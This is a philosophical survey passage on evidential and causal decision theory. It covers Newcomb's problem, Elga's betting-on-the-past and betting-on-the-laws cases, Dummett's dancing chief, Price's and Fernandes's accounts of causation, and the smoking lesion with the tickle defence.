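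Elga proves the related result that, if D is more likely than not, no way of supposing can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. An agent who supposes different acts must let the past or the laws vary with them, although she knows she affects neither. This gives the histories picture some support. Defenders of CDT often contrast EDT, which lets the past vary with the act, with a theory that holds fixed everything the agent can't affect. No suppositional theory can do that in these cases. But the result doesn't settle whether the past or the laws should vary, or whether a better past would be a reason to do the act that goes with it.

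The proof also assumes that the cells with zeros stay at zero when the agent supposes an act. A causal decision theorist who allows impossible worlds could reject this assumption, but would then face the drawbacks that Schwarz and Dorr see in such worlds.

One could deny Bet instead. Elga mentions that the decision theorist Bales has some sympathy for the idea that our choices influence which laws obtain. This is easier to believe if the laws only summarize what happens, as followers of David Hume hold, because our acts are among the things that happen. But a defender of CDT who accepted the idea could hardly complain that EDT lets people influence things by magic, since EDT doesn't say that anyone influences the laws of nature.

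### Is the past just another predictor?

Schwarz doesn't think that Betting on the Past is a serious problem for CDT. In the precise version, H is in effect a prediction that the agent will take Bet 2. It would be good news if the past had made this prediction true, but she can't do anything about that now. She can control whether she gets the extra $9. Schwarz has no strong intuitions about the case, but he leans towards Bet 1. He suspects that Ahmed's readers favour Bet 2 because they first meet the version in which P is under the agent's control.

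Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, also treats the laws as a predictor. She distinguishes being unsure whether D is true from being unsure what D predicts the agent will do. The prediction depends on extremely specific facts about the initial conditions, so an agent can be very confident of a deterministic theory without having any idea which act it predicts. Fusco compares D to Dolly, the agent's old roommate, who is very good at predicting her choices. If the agent should take both boxes when Dolly is the predictor, perhaps she should do the equivalent when the predictor is a law of nature.

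The comparison makes Bet 1 more reasonable than it first appeared. An agent who takes it will almost certainly lose $1, but she can say that she would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2, just as a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that she would otherwise have got nothing. But if Dolly makes a mistake, she is still Dolly and any money she put in the box is still there, whereas if the agent does something that D and the past rule out, D is false. To say that Bet 2 would have lost her $10, the agent has to consider a history in which a theory she is nearly certain of is false. That may be acceptable in Betting on the Past, where she doesn't care about the laws, but in Betting on the Laws the same way of supposing leads her to deny what she believes.

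This is why Schwarz regards Laws as the harder case. He shares Ahmed's intuition that the agent should affirm the theory she has strong evidence for. But Elga proved that no single method of supposing can support both this verdict and the two-boxer's option in the second problem. Schwarz now thinks that CDT may give no verdict in either case, because its method of supposing isn't defined for the propositions involved, and that there may be no fact about what the agent should do. This view is consistent with the proof, but he has to give up the verdict about Laws that he found so obvious.

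Fusco hopes to keep both verdicts. Elga's proof applies the method of supposing to the same credences in both problems, and she rejects this assumption. She favours a version of CDT, going back to Skyrms, on which an agent's credences change as she deliberates and learns what she is inclined to do. If an agent is about to raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second, her opinions about the past will differ between the two, so there is no reason to use the same numbers for both problems in Elga's table.

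However, a change in the agent's confidence about her own act isn't enough by itself. On Lewis's account of what would have happened, betting against L keeps an advantage equal to the probability that L is false, even if she is almost certain she will bet on L. Elga's result about holding both H and D fixed also applies to each problem separately, as long as D remains more likely than not. So this defence of CDT also needs a different account of how the agent gets from her credences to the probabilities she uses to evaluate her acts.

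Schwarz and Fusco both reject the histories picture for Betting on the Past, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. They hold that an act's being evidence of a good past is no reason to do it.

### Are these decisions at all?

Joyce, as we saw, thinks that an agent whose act is determined has no real choice, and so should compare her options on the assumption that it isn't. In the precise version of Betting on the Past, this means assuming that L is false. Nothing then links the past to her choice, and Bet 1 is $9 better. (Elga notes that Joyce's position is subtler than this, because he mainly denies that the case is a genuine Newcomb problem. In conversation with McNamara, Joyce also stressed that someone who is certain of determinism can still see herself as free in general.)

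This tells an agent who is 99% confident of L to ignore that 99% when she places her bet. Kment's counterexample shows how costly the advice can be. The agent must bet on determinism or on indeterminism, with these payoffs:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If she has no real choice under determinism, and so considers only the second column, she should bet on indeterminism for the sake of $1. But if she is 99% confident of determinism whichever way she bets, betting on indeterminism has an expected value of about −$990,000. Joyce may be able to explain why his reasoning doesn't extend to this case, but he can't simply say that she has a choice here, because if determinism is true, this act is determined too.

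Williamson and Sandgren make a similar suggestion about Betting on the Laws, in a later paper that Elga and Kment both discuss. As one of several possible strategies, they propose that in a genuine decision, the facts about what each act would lead to must not depend on what the agent does. Betting on the Laws fails this test on Lewis's account. If L is true and the agent bets on it, a bet on L would win. If she had bet against L, L would have been false, and it would not have been true that a bet on L would win. They conclude that decision theory needn't cover the case, and they try to explain why it still seems like a decision.

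Their argument covers only some ways of dividing up the possibilities, but Elga argues that looking for a better one probably won't help. Any division that held both the past and the laws fixed would give a way of supposing an act that also held both fixed, and he has proved that no such way exists. He thinks one could take this as a reason to deny that his two problems are genuine decisions, or to stop evaluating acts by supposing them.

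It is hard to believe that Laws isn't a decision. Suppose a physicist believes a deterministic theory and raises her hand in a seminar when someone asks who accepts it. She is in nearly the same situation as Elga's agent. She has to answer, she wants to tell the truth, and she knows which answer is more likely to be true. If decision theory doesn't apply to her choice, it leaves out a very ordinary act only because of the subject of the question. Denying that Laws is a decision avoids the histories picture without showing that anything is wrong with it.

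### Ignoring outcomes that would break a law

Other causal decision theorists accept that the agent should take Bet 2 and try to explain why without becoming evidentialists. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, begin with Simone, who is convinced that the laws are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99% likely to be true. If she accepts, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if the proposition is true, the past and the laws determine that she won't accept.

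Under CDT, the expected value of accepting is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Yet she would win the car only if the laws were different from what they are. If she accepts the bet, she will lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet in the hope of winning the car, and Kment makes the same charge against CDT.

In their theory, Selective CDT, the agent leaves out an outcome if she is certain that the act could lead to it only by breaking a law. She then rescales the remaining probabilities and calculates as before. Accepting the bet is worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she should refuse. In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can't say which outcomes would break a law, so she leaves nothing out and takes both boxes.

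This concedes a good deal to defenders of EDT, who say that an agent should compare only the histories that could happen. Selective CDT does the same when she is certain which outcomes the laws exclude. But Selective CDT can fail when every outcome is lawful for some other reason. Kment adds a coin to Betting on the Past. Someone tossed it yesterday, out of the agent's sight, and it had a 60% chance of landing tails. Let P again be the proposition that the past and the laws determined her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. A losing bet costs nothing.

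If she takes Bet 1, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she wins if it landed tails, which has probability 0.6. She should clearly take Bet 2. But depending on the coin, she could win or lose either bet without breaking any law, so Selective CDT doesn't leave out any outcomes. If her credence in P is 0.5, the theory values Bet 1 at $0.70 and Bet 2 at $0.30, because it still counts histories in which she takes Bet 1 and wins because P is true, which can't happen.

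Selective CDT also doesn't solve Betting on the Laws by itself. That case requires a second change, and Kment complains that the two problems then have unrelated solutions.

Kment's own theory handles both. It evaluates each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with all the facts the agent doesn't affect. In Betting on the Past, Bet 1 is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so it is worth −$1, and Bet 2 is worth $1. The coin poses no problem either. In Betting on the Laws, the theory usually tells the agent to bet on L, because she considers the same laws whichever bet she evaluates. Kment thus accepts the histories picture only for agents who believe that the past determines their acts.

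"Usually" is important, because in some versions of Laws the theory tells the agent to deny a theory that she thinks is true. Kment describes one with three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| L is true, and the past determines that she denies it | 0.6 |
| L is true, and the past determines that she affirms it | 0.1 |
| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and there is a 1 in 7 chance that she affirms it | 0.3 |

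She is 70% confident of L, and neither answer would be evidence for or against it. On EDT, affirming L therefore has a 70% chance of being right and denying it has a 30% chance. On Kment's theory, however, she must first assume that affirming L is possible, which rules out the first row. That leaves a probability of 0.1 that L is true and 0.3 that it is false, so affirming L has only a 25% chance of being right. When she assumes that denying L is possible, she rules out the second row, and denying L has a one-third chance of being right, so on this theory she should deny it.

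Kment thinks this is plausible on reflection. Supposing that the agent affirms L rules out the first row, and he sees no reason for the odds between the other two to change, since she affects neither. But this verdict conflicts with Elga's premise Bet, which requires her to endorse the theory in every case of this kind. The verdict is also hard to explain to her. She believes L, her answer has no bearing on whether L is true, and she wants only to be right, but the decision theory requires her to say that L is false.

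### What should the agent hold fixed?

McNamara keeps the idea that an agent should do what would have the best outcome, but argues that the meaning of "would" depends on context even when we set aside reasoning from an act back to its causes. He borrows an example from Dorr about Frank, who has devoted his career to defending a true deterministic law. Frank is debating Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false, so Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. This sounds absurd because when people discuss whether a law is true, they hold its truth fixed while they imagine other small changes.

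McNamara proposes that context makes certain questions salient and that we hold their answers fixed. In a decision, the agent's act must not cause the answers, and each answer must be compatible with every act. In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true. With the answer held fixed, the bet on L is worth $0.90 and the bet against it $0.10, so the agent should bet on L.

The precise version of Betting on the Past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, and holding its answer fixed makes Bet 1 $9 better. The other starts from whether L is true:

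| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L and H are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

This table resembles one that Ahmed considers, and it describes the same bets as the first table. But Bet 1 no longer dominates, because Bet 2 is better in the first column, which has nearly all the probability. The agent can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, since H and L together leave only one bet possible. McNamara concludes that it is indeterminate what would have happened if she had bet differently, and that she should hold neither answer fixed. On his way of assigning probabilities to indeterminate conditionals, her credence that a bet would win then equals the probability that it wins given that she takes it. So the figures are the same for CDT and EDT, and both recommend Bet 2.

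According to McNamara, the only relevant question in Newcomb's problem is how much money is in the opaque box. The agent holds the answer fixed and takes both boxes. McNamara argues that the agent can't hold fixed whether the predictor is right, because that depends causally on what she does. She could make the prediction wrong by acting against it, but she has no such influence on whether L is true. This principled difference between the usual version of Newcomb's problem and Betting on the Past answers Elga's claim that the argument for the dominant act applies equally to both.

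It doesn't separate Betting on the Past from every version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is the collection of tiny beings described earlier, whose success the laws guarantee, and the agent is nearly certain of those laws and of how the beings work. She can divide the possibilities by whether she is right about the laws and the beings, and nothing she does this morning affects that. If she is right, taking one box gets her $1,000,000 and taking both gets her $1,000. There are again two competing questions, and McNamara's reasoning about Betting on the Past seems to recommend taking one box.

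He could reply that this second question isn't salient to someone thinking about the boxes. But an agent could make it salient by drawing a different table, and it would be strange if that changed what she ought to do when her credences, her desires and the contents of the box stayed the same. If the question does count, McNamara, like Kment, would tell some agents to take one box for the sake of a million dollars that those agents did nothing to put there.

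## Can a choice settle the past without affecting it?

Defenders of EDT can grant that one-boxers did nothing to put the million in the box. They answer charge 4 by saying that an act can settle a fact without affecting it. An act affects a fact by causing it, and settles a fact when the fact holds in every history compatible with the act. If we hold deterministic laws fixed, Drescher settles that the universe was in a raising state a billion years ago by raising his hand, without affecting that state.

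An act can settle a fact trivially. Two and two make four in every history compatible with scratching one's nose, so scratching one's nose settles that two and two make four. An agent has something like a choice about a fact only if one of her options settles that it holds and another settles that it doesn't. With a perfect predictor, the two options in Newcomb's problem meet this condition for whether the million is in the box. With a 90% predictor they don't, because histories in which the prediction doesn't match the act are still possible. A defender can then say only that the box is more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

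Even with a perfect predictor, it may seem absurd to do something now for the sake of what has already happened.

### The chief who dances too late

Dummett examined this apparent absurdity in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), five years before Nozick's essay on Newcomb's problem. He starts with a father who hears on the radio that the ship carrying his son sank two hours ago with few survivors, and who prays that his son was not among the drowned. Some theologians would call this prayer blasphemous, because not even God can change the past. Dummett replies that the father is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning, and that a God who knows the future could have taken the prayer into account. He adds that if humans could have such foreknowledge, a person might likewise do something so that someone would already have foreseen it and acted on that knowledge. This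 is very close to a one-boxer's reason for taking one box, but Dummett doesn't develop the idea.

He turns instead to a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt every two years to prove their courage. They spend two days travelling, two hunting and two coming home. Observers then tell the chief whether the young men were brave. The chief believes that his dancing makes them brave, and he dances for all six days, including the last two, when the hunt is over. A visitor tells him to stop after the fourth day, arguing that more dancing is superfluous if the young men have been brave and useless if they haven't.

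Dummett points out that fatalists used the same argument in London during the bombing. Either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't. If it will, going to the shelter won't help, and if it won't, you don't need to go. Almost nobody accepts this as a reason to stay out of the shelter, and the argument against the chief differs from it only in tense.

Dummett finds the mistake in the fatalist's use of "if". Suppose I am going to survive. In one sense of "if", it follows that if I take no precautions, I will survive. But in that sense it can also be true that if I take no precautions, I will be killed. Both sentences are true as long as I do take precautions. The fatalist therefore can't use the first to show that precautions make no difference, and the visitor can't use the corresponding sentence about the dance.

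In this weak sense, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If the chief dances and the men were brave, "if he doesn't dance, they weren't brave" is true simply because he does dance. The same would be true of whistling if he happened to whistle. So Dummett's reply defeats the visitor's argument without giving the chief a reason to dance. That reason has to come from experience. An earlier chief danced for only four days each time, with disastrous results. The present chief has twice fallen ill after four days, and the young men behaved badly both times. He concludes that he can make it more probable that they were brave, which counts as a reason under EDT.

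The visitor has one more idea. He challenges the chief to dance after the observers have reported that the young men were cowards. If the chief can do this, the link between dancing and bravery looks weaker. If his legs mysteriously refuse to move, dancing isn't in his power after all, and by trying to dance he only finds out how the hunt went. But it could also turn out that someone had bribed the observers, and that the men had been brave. If this kept happening whenever he danced, the chief would stop trusting adverse reports on days when he meant to dance. Dummett concludes that nobody can hold on to all of these beliefs:

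- The act is correlated with the earlier event.
- The agent can do the act or not, as she chooses.
- She can find out whether the event happened independently of whether she intends to do the act.

For future events, we readily give up the last belief. For example, I don't expect to know whether I will survive tonight's raid independently of whether I intend to go to the shelter. For past events, most people would rather give up one of the other two. Dummett finds it paradoxical and unnatural to prefer giving up the last belief for past events too, but he knows of no argument that would force someone to abandon that preference.

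A one-boxer doesn't have to give up any of them in the usual version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a friend looks in the box and tells her that it is empty. She can still take one box and trust her friend. The predictor's record concerns people who don't know what is in the box, so her act stopped being evidence about the contents once she knew them. Dummett doesn't let the chief say that dancing works only if he doesn't already know the outcome, because that would make the chief's causal beliefs too different from ours. A one-boxer can make the equivalent claim because she doesn't think her choice causally influences the contents.

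Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that the idea of bringing about the past is no more problematic than that of bringing about the future. But he argues that we can make sense of it without limiting what the agent knows. This is plausible for causes, which don't usually stop working because someone has learned the result. The one-boxer's case, however, rests on evidence, and a choice gives no further evidence about a result the agent already knows.

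### Changing the past and controlling it

Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system that is copied on Monday and makes a choice on Friday. Its program and its Monday state determine that choice, and making the choice doesn't change the Monday state. A fridge can hold milk one day and juice the next, but if it held milk at noon on Monday, nobody can later make it have held juice then. Carlsmith accepts that we can't change the past in this sense. He thinks the system can still control something about the past, because it decides on Friday what its Monday state was always going to lead to. It could check this afterwards by taking a copy stored since Monday, giving it the same inputs and watching it make the same choice.

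To make this less strange, he compares the past with the future, which is just as fixed in a deterministic world. Nobody can take something that was going to happen and make it not happen, but we still decide things about the future. Someone who hopes to live in a universe where she eats a sandwich today can make one and eat it, and she will then learn that she always lived in such a universe. If we can have this kind of control over a fixed future, then the fact that the past is fixed doesn't by itself rule out control over the past.

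The argument works against a critic who relies only on fixity. It doesn't show that we control the past in the same way as the future, because the sandwich and the million have different histories. The agent's decision is one of the steps that lead from the universe's early state to the sandwich. The million reached the box by another route, which branched off before the agent decided anything. Carlsmith's Monday state seems more like the sandwich than the million does, but only because he describes it by the act it leads to, as Drescher does with his raising state.

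In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) gives an example that separates fixity from causation. God offers an agent an opaque box, which she can collect tomorrow. The box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin tossed at midnight lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. She can also take $1,000 now. Satan truthfully tells her that, according to his crystal ball, the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who decline the $1,000 and heads for 99% of those who take it. Her expected payoff is $990,000 given that she declines and $11,000 given that she takes it, so EDT recommends declining. A causal decision theorist who thinks the agent can't influence a fair coin will tell her to take the $1,000.

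Nothing in this example has happened yet, so a critic can't say that the agent is trying to choose her past. Yet the disagreement is the same as in Newcomb's problem. If giving up the $1,000 is unreasonable here, it must be because she has no influence on the coin. This objection is charge 2 again, which the parity argument doesn't rebut.

### Practising with play money

Carlsmith takes another thought experiment from Drescher. Before she faces Newcomb's problem, the agent plays as many practice rounds as she likes with play money. The predictor fills a new opaque box or leaves it empty before each round. The box is full whenever she takes only that one and empty whenever she takes both. She tries to fool the predictor by lunging for the second box at the last moment, following long chains of reasoning, and even taking hallucinogens, but it is right every time. She begins to feel like a magician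 who can decide what went into the box. When she plays for real money, Carlsmith expects her to feel that only two outcomes are available and that she already knows which act goes with each.

The rounds give her good evidence that the predictor is reliable. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. But a two-boxer who watched the rounds would agree that the predictor is reliable, and would expect to win only $1,000. Carlsmith grants that, in the causal decision theorist's sense of "would", the agent would have had $1,000 more in every one-boxing round if she had taken both boxes. He says he has no especially deep answer to this.

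Her feeling of control isn't much evidence either, since people can have it about things they don't influence. But the rounds resemble an experiment. She varies her choice in every way she can think of, and the contents of the box vary with it. In most other settings, a scientist who got this result would conclude that one thing was affecting the other. She has to reject that conclusion because the story rules it out, though she may reasonably wonder whether to believe the story.

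For the rounds to go like this, the predictor also has to be extraordinarily good, able to foresee whims and drugged lunges as well as considered choices. Carlsmith acknowledges that the thought experiment works much better with a very detailed model of the agent. He thinks she should still take one box if the predictor is accurate only when the money is real, because the choice with real money is the one she has to make. But then she would learn nothing from the practice rounds, and she would lose the feeling of control that made one-boxing attractive.

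### Is deciding only finding out?

A more radical reply to charge 4 is that nobody chooses between histories in the way the critic fears, because deciding is a way of learning which history is actual. *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a 2018 post by shminux on the forum LessWrong, defends this view. Shminux compares us to passengers in a car who think they are driving it. We see new landscapes, update our map of what is coming, and experience some of our predictions as choices. On this view, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is trivial. In one possible world the agent is a one-boxer and gets $1 million, and in the other she is a two-boxer and gets $1,000. By deciding, she finds out which world she is in.

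On this view, EDT involves no impossible freedom, but nobody has any freedom over the future either. Commenters on the post objected that people steer things all the time. They said that real cars have steering wheels, and that after a driverless car crashes, investigators ask what it saw and decided. Shminux replied that physics has no "top-down causation", in which a decision moves the particles.

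One commenter showed that decisions can have effects without any such thing. Let l be a complete microscopic state of the world and t(l) the state that follows it. Let f(l) be the large-scale description of l, in terms of people, cars and so on, and let T(h) be the set of large-scale descriptions that can follow the description h. The two levels fit together if

f(t(l)) ∈ T(f(l)) for every l

The large-scale laws always allow whatever the particles do next. A decision can then be a cause in the large-scale description while the particles obey their own laws, and neither level interferes with the other. Shminux accepted this as a useful description and considered it a form of compatibilism. But if a passenger's decision can cause the car to turn, then the passenger is driving it.

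The view also makes advice hard to explain. Shminux says that thinking of decisions as discoveries leads to better decisions, and that the partners in a prisoner's dilemma would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading the post. When a commenter asked whether this was a recommendation, shminux answered that recommending and deciding only feel like picking a possible world. In reply to another commenter, shminux denied proposing a decision theory. But an agent can't work out what to do from a list of worlds and their payoffs. If she discovers that she is a two-boxer, then on this view she learns that she lives in a worse world, but it is hard to see what mistake she has made.

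A compatibilist can see a point in giving advice, because reading a good argument can be part of what causes someone to cooperate. An agent usually learns what she will do by comparing her options, and she would have learned something else if she had preferred a different one. Someone who read a perfectly accurate brain scan could learn the same fact without deciding anything. So an agent does learn about her world by deciding, including parts of its past, but deciding isn't only a way of learning. This leaves open whether she should count what she would learn about the past in favour of an act.

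### Causes as advice for deciders

Price thinks she should, at least sometimes, because he thinks causal beliefs matter to us as guides to evidence. He models this on the relation between chance and credence. If I know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, I should normally be 50% confident that it will. Chance is useful because it guides credence in this way. But if I also had a reliable crystal ball, I should follow that instead. We could then say either that the chance was different from what we had thought or that this was an exception to the rule that credence should follow chance, but we should make the same bets either way.

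Price proposes that causal dependence advises an agent about the conditional probabilities she needs for EDT. On his proposal, B depends causally on A just in case an expert agent, working out the value of bringing about A, would take

P(B | A) ≠ P(B)

EDT and CDT then always agree. If one-boxing is evidence of the million from the agent's point of view, it counts as a cause of the million, and Newcomb's problem involves backward causation. Anyone who dislikes this usage can keep the ordinary notion of cause and treat Newcomb's problem as an exception to CDT. Price recommends one-boxing either way. He thinks the only mistake is to keep the ordinary notion of cause while insisting that CDT has no exceptions.

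This could make charge 1 true by definition, since one-boxing would influence the past. Price uses a test to avoid calling every correlation a cause. Suppose a random device assigns people to take one box or both. If the one-boxers still do better, their act is evidence of the right kind. If the advantage disappears, a deliberating agent should ignore the correlation.

Suppose one predictor is a seer who foresees the random assignment with 90% accuracy. The other studies people's characters and is 90% accurate when they choose for themselves, but can't foresee the random device and fills half of the boxes.

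| | Average for those assigned one box | Average for those assigned both |
|---|---|---|
| The seer | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| The judge of character | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Price thinks an agent should take one box when the predictor is the seer and both when it is the judge of character. He expects even fairly realistic predictors to be like the judge of character, so he defends one-boxing when the predictor is supernatural and rejects it when someone examines a brain and makes a good forecast. Carlsmith would take one box in both cases, provided the correlation held for real choices. An agent who follows EDT and is 90% confident of a correct forecast whichever act she takes would also take one box in both.

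Price develops Dummett's test to explain why someone who isn't using a random device should choose as if she were. While an agent is deliberating, she has a special authority over what she will do. If someone told her about an earlier event that was supposed to be correlated with one act, she could do the other and break the correlation. Price concludes that she can't treat her act as correlated with anything she could, in principle, know about before she decides.

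This seems too strong. An agent who hasn't seen the results of a brain scan can't set out to defy them. If she were told the results, she might choose differently, but she would then be in a different situation from the one the scan was used to forecast. Price's principle also casts doubt on his own verdict about the seer, because a friend could look in a box and report its contents. His test gives plausible answers when a correlation depends on people not thinking about it, but it is less convincing when the predictor has already taken the agent's thinking into account.

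Price also asks two-boxers why a rational agent should care about causes, except as evidence of what will follow from her acts. He notes that Lewis called the dispute "hopelessly deadlocked", and takes this to mean that two-boxers have no independent justification. A two-boxer could answer that we care about causes because we want to make things happen. This isn't an independent justification, but neither is the one-boxer's claim that we should care about evidence even where we can't make anything happen.

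### How deliberation weakens evidence about the past

In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) also explains causation by its use in deliberation. On her account, events of type A cause events of type B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in what she calls proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Taking an umbrella causes staying dry because someone who decides to take one to stay dry has good reason to expect to stay dry. While the agent deliberates, her beliefs must leave open how she will decide, but her decision must settle what she will do.

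Fernandes uses this account to explain why we don't normally act for the sake of the past. Deliberation comes before a decision, and it undermines the evidence the decision would otherwise give about earlier events. Suppose people in a village usually put on boots in the morning only when it has rained overnight. A neighbour who sees a gardener in boots can infer that it rained. But if the gardener puts them on because she wants it to have rained, her wish explains why she is wearing them, so they give her no evidence about the weather. If she puts them on to keep her feet dry, she still has good evidence that her feet will be dry.

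This difference between past and future is real, and it doesn't assume that only the past is fixed. It explains better than the parity argument why we ordinarily act only for the sake of the future. But the explanation fails if the predictor is good enough. The gardener's wish for rain played no part in the weather, whereas the predictor foresaw the agent's deliberation, including her wish to find the million. Her deciding to take one box for the sake of the million is therefore still excellent evidence that the million is there.

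Fernandes's definition seems to make one-boxing a cause of the full box here, unless something about the case prevents the agent from deliberating properly. Someone who thinks the predictor's forecast plainly has no later cause could treat this as a counterexample. Accepting the definition means saying that one-boxing affects the past, which most defenders of EDT have tried hard to deny. A third option is to reject the definition but keep the account of why deliberation usually destroys evidence about the past. One-boxing is then reasonable in the rare cases where that evidence survives, if such evidence is enough to make an act reasonable.

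### The direction of time in physics

Two-boxers may prefer an account of causation that doesn't start from deliberation. Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that causal concepts depend on the user's situation, so creatures in other circumstances would apply them differently. Dummett thought that even intelligent trees, able to watch the world but never act in it, could see the direction of causation. He imagined them watching events run backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around the pip out of the soil, and the apple rolls along the ground, leaps up and attaches itself to a branch. The trees could explain hardly any of this by earlier events and would have to treat the motion of countless molecules in the soil as a coincidence, but explanations that started from later events would work well.

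The fundamental laws don't supply this direction by themselves. Fernandes illustrates this with 26 billiard balls that obey Newton's laws. The positions and velocities of all the balls at one time fix their positions and velocities at every earlier and later time. The laws don't identify one ball's movement as the cause of another's.

One possible source of the direction is statistical physics. In a well-known version from 2000, the philosopher David Albert assumes that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which means roughly that it was highly ordered. Given this assumption, footprints, photographs and memories are good records of the past, and we have nothing comparable for the future. If we hold the large-scale present fixed, including these records, and vary only a tiny detail in someone's brain that makes the difference between two decisions, the likely histories will have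 mostly the same recorded past but can have vastly different futures.

In Newcomb's problem, the money in the box and the predictor's note of its forecast are both part of the large-scale present. On this account, we hold both fixed when we vary the decision, so one-boxing doesn't cause the million to be there and requires no hidden influence on the past.

It doesn't follow that one-boxing is a mistake. Let R be a description of the large-scale present outside the agent's head, including what is in the box. The agent doesn't know which R is true. Both sides can agree that, given R, her act makes no difference to whether the box is full. They still disagree about how to weight each R, just as they did about prehistories. EDT uses P(R | A), while CDT uses P(R). We can learn from the physics which facts don't depend causally on the decision, but not whether an agent who is ignorant of those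 facts should use her act as evidence about them.

Fernandes similarly argues that statistical accounts in general may correctly identify the relations we call causal, but that we still need to explain why those relations should matter when we decide. If they matter because they normally coincide with the evidence that survives deliberation, then a reliable predictor creates an exception, and one-boxing can be reasonable even though it doesn't cause the prediction. If they matter for some other reason, a two-boxer can use that reason to show that one-boxing is a mistake, but the low entropy of the early universe doesn't provide it.

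## When does acting on good news achieve nothing but the news?

The smoking lesion is the usual example of evidence that seems to be no reason to act. In this story, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. Smoking itself doesn't cause cancer, and quitting doesn't affect the lesion. The common view is that someone who knows all this and enjoys smoking should smoke. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the case as relatively uncontroversial, and Newcomb's problem as one of the most controversial in the literature.

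Suppose the agent's credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Having the lesion is worth −100 to her, and smoking is worth 10. Then

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−100) + 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) = −20

and EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, she uses the same credence in the lesion for both acts, so smoking is worth 10 more whatever that credence is.

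If she abstains, either she has had the lesion for years or she has never had it. Both histories are consistent with logic, with the biology in the story and with everything she knows. So if abstaining is a mistake, it isn't because she compared impossible histories. This is still true if the correlation is perfect and she gives no weight to histories in which she smokes without the lesion or has the lesion without smoking. EDT then values smoking at −90 and abstaining at 0, and the two remaining kinds of history are as consistent as the two in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Anyone who thinks this consistency justifies taking one box should think it also justifies abstaining.

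A defender of EDT can accept that conclusion, or try to show that EDT doesn't really tell her to abstain.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells took the second course in the early 1980s. If the lesion makes a rational person smoke, he argued, it must do so through her beliefs and desires, because those are what she acts on. She can notice them before she acts. Suppose the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke, and the agent notices that she has one. Her credence in the lesion should go up to 0.8 straight away, and what she does next gives her no further evidence. Now

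V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−100) + 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.8 × (−100) = −80

and EDT recommends smoking. She has already had the bad news, and abstaining can't take it back. If she looks for an urge and finds none, her credence might be 0.2 whatever she does. Smoking is then worth −10 and abstaining −20, assuming she would enjoy it just as much. Either way smoking is better by 10, as CDT implied all along.

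The urge screens off the act from the lesion. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the general argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the hidden cause and A the act. Eells assumes that, given T, the hidden cause makes no further difference to what she does:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T, the act is no evidence about the hidden cause:

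P(C | A & T) = P(C | T)

An agent who knows T gets no news about the lesion by abstaining. Philosophers call T a "metatickle", after an imagined tickle in the little finger that an agent facing Newcomb's problem feels if and only if the million is in the box.

Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem and concluded that EDT recommends taking both boxes. A defender who wants EDT to recommend smoking and also one-boxing therefore needs the metatickle to work in one case and fail in the other. This is possible because the two cases require very different amounts of self-knowledge. Let g be the gap between the probability of the good state given the auspicious act and its probability given the other act. In the smoking lesion, g starts at 0.6. Abstaining gains 100g in expected value and loses 10, so EDT recommends smoking once g is below 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains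 $1,000,000 × g and costs $1,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing only if g is below 0.001. A smoker who knows herself fairly well might think the lesion 75% likely if she smokes and 70% likely if she doesn't. EDT would then recommend smoking, but with the same gap in Newcomb's problem it would still favour one-boxing by $49,000.

Lewis objected that the defence works only for people who know their own minds. Someone might be unable to tell how strong her desires are, or the lesion might make her reach for a cigarette without first making her want one. EDT could then still tell her to abstain, and Lewis thought a decision theory should give good advice to people like her too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every decision theory demands a lot of its users. CDT, for example, requires an agent to identify all the relevant causal relationships,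 which she may be unable to do. The general point is fair, but it doesn't help much with the smoker. She already knows that smoking is harmless, which is all the causal knowledge she needs to follow CDT. To follow EDT, she also has to know why she wants the cigarette.

### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

Eells didn't explain in much detail how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires. Jeffrey, who also came to think that EDT could recommend two-boxing, pointed to deliberation. In his view, the beliefs and desires that matter are those the agent has when she finishes deliberating, and by then she can learn little more from her act.

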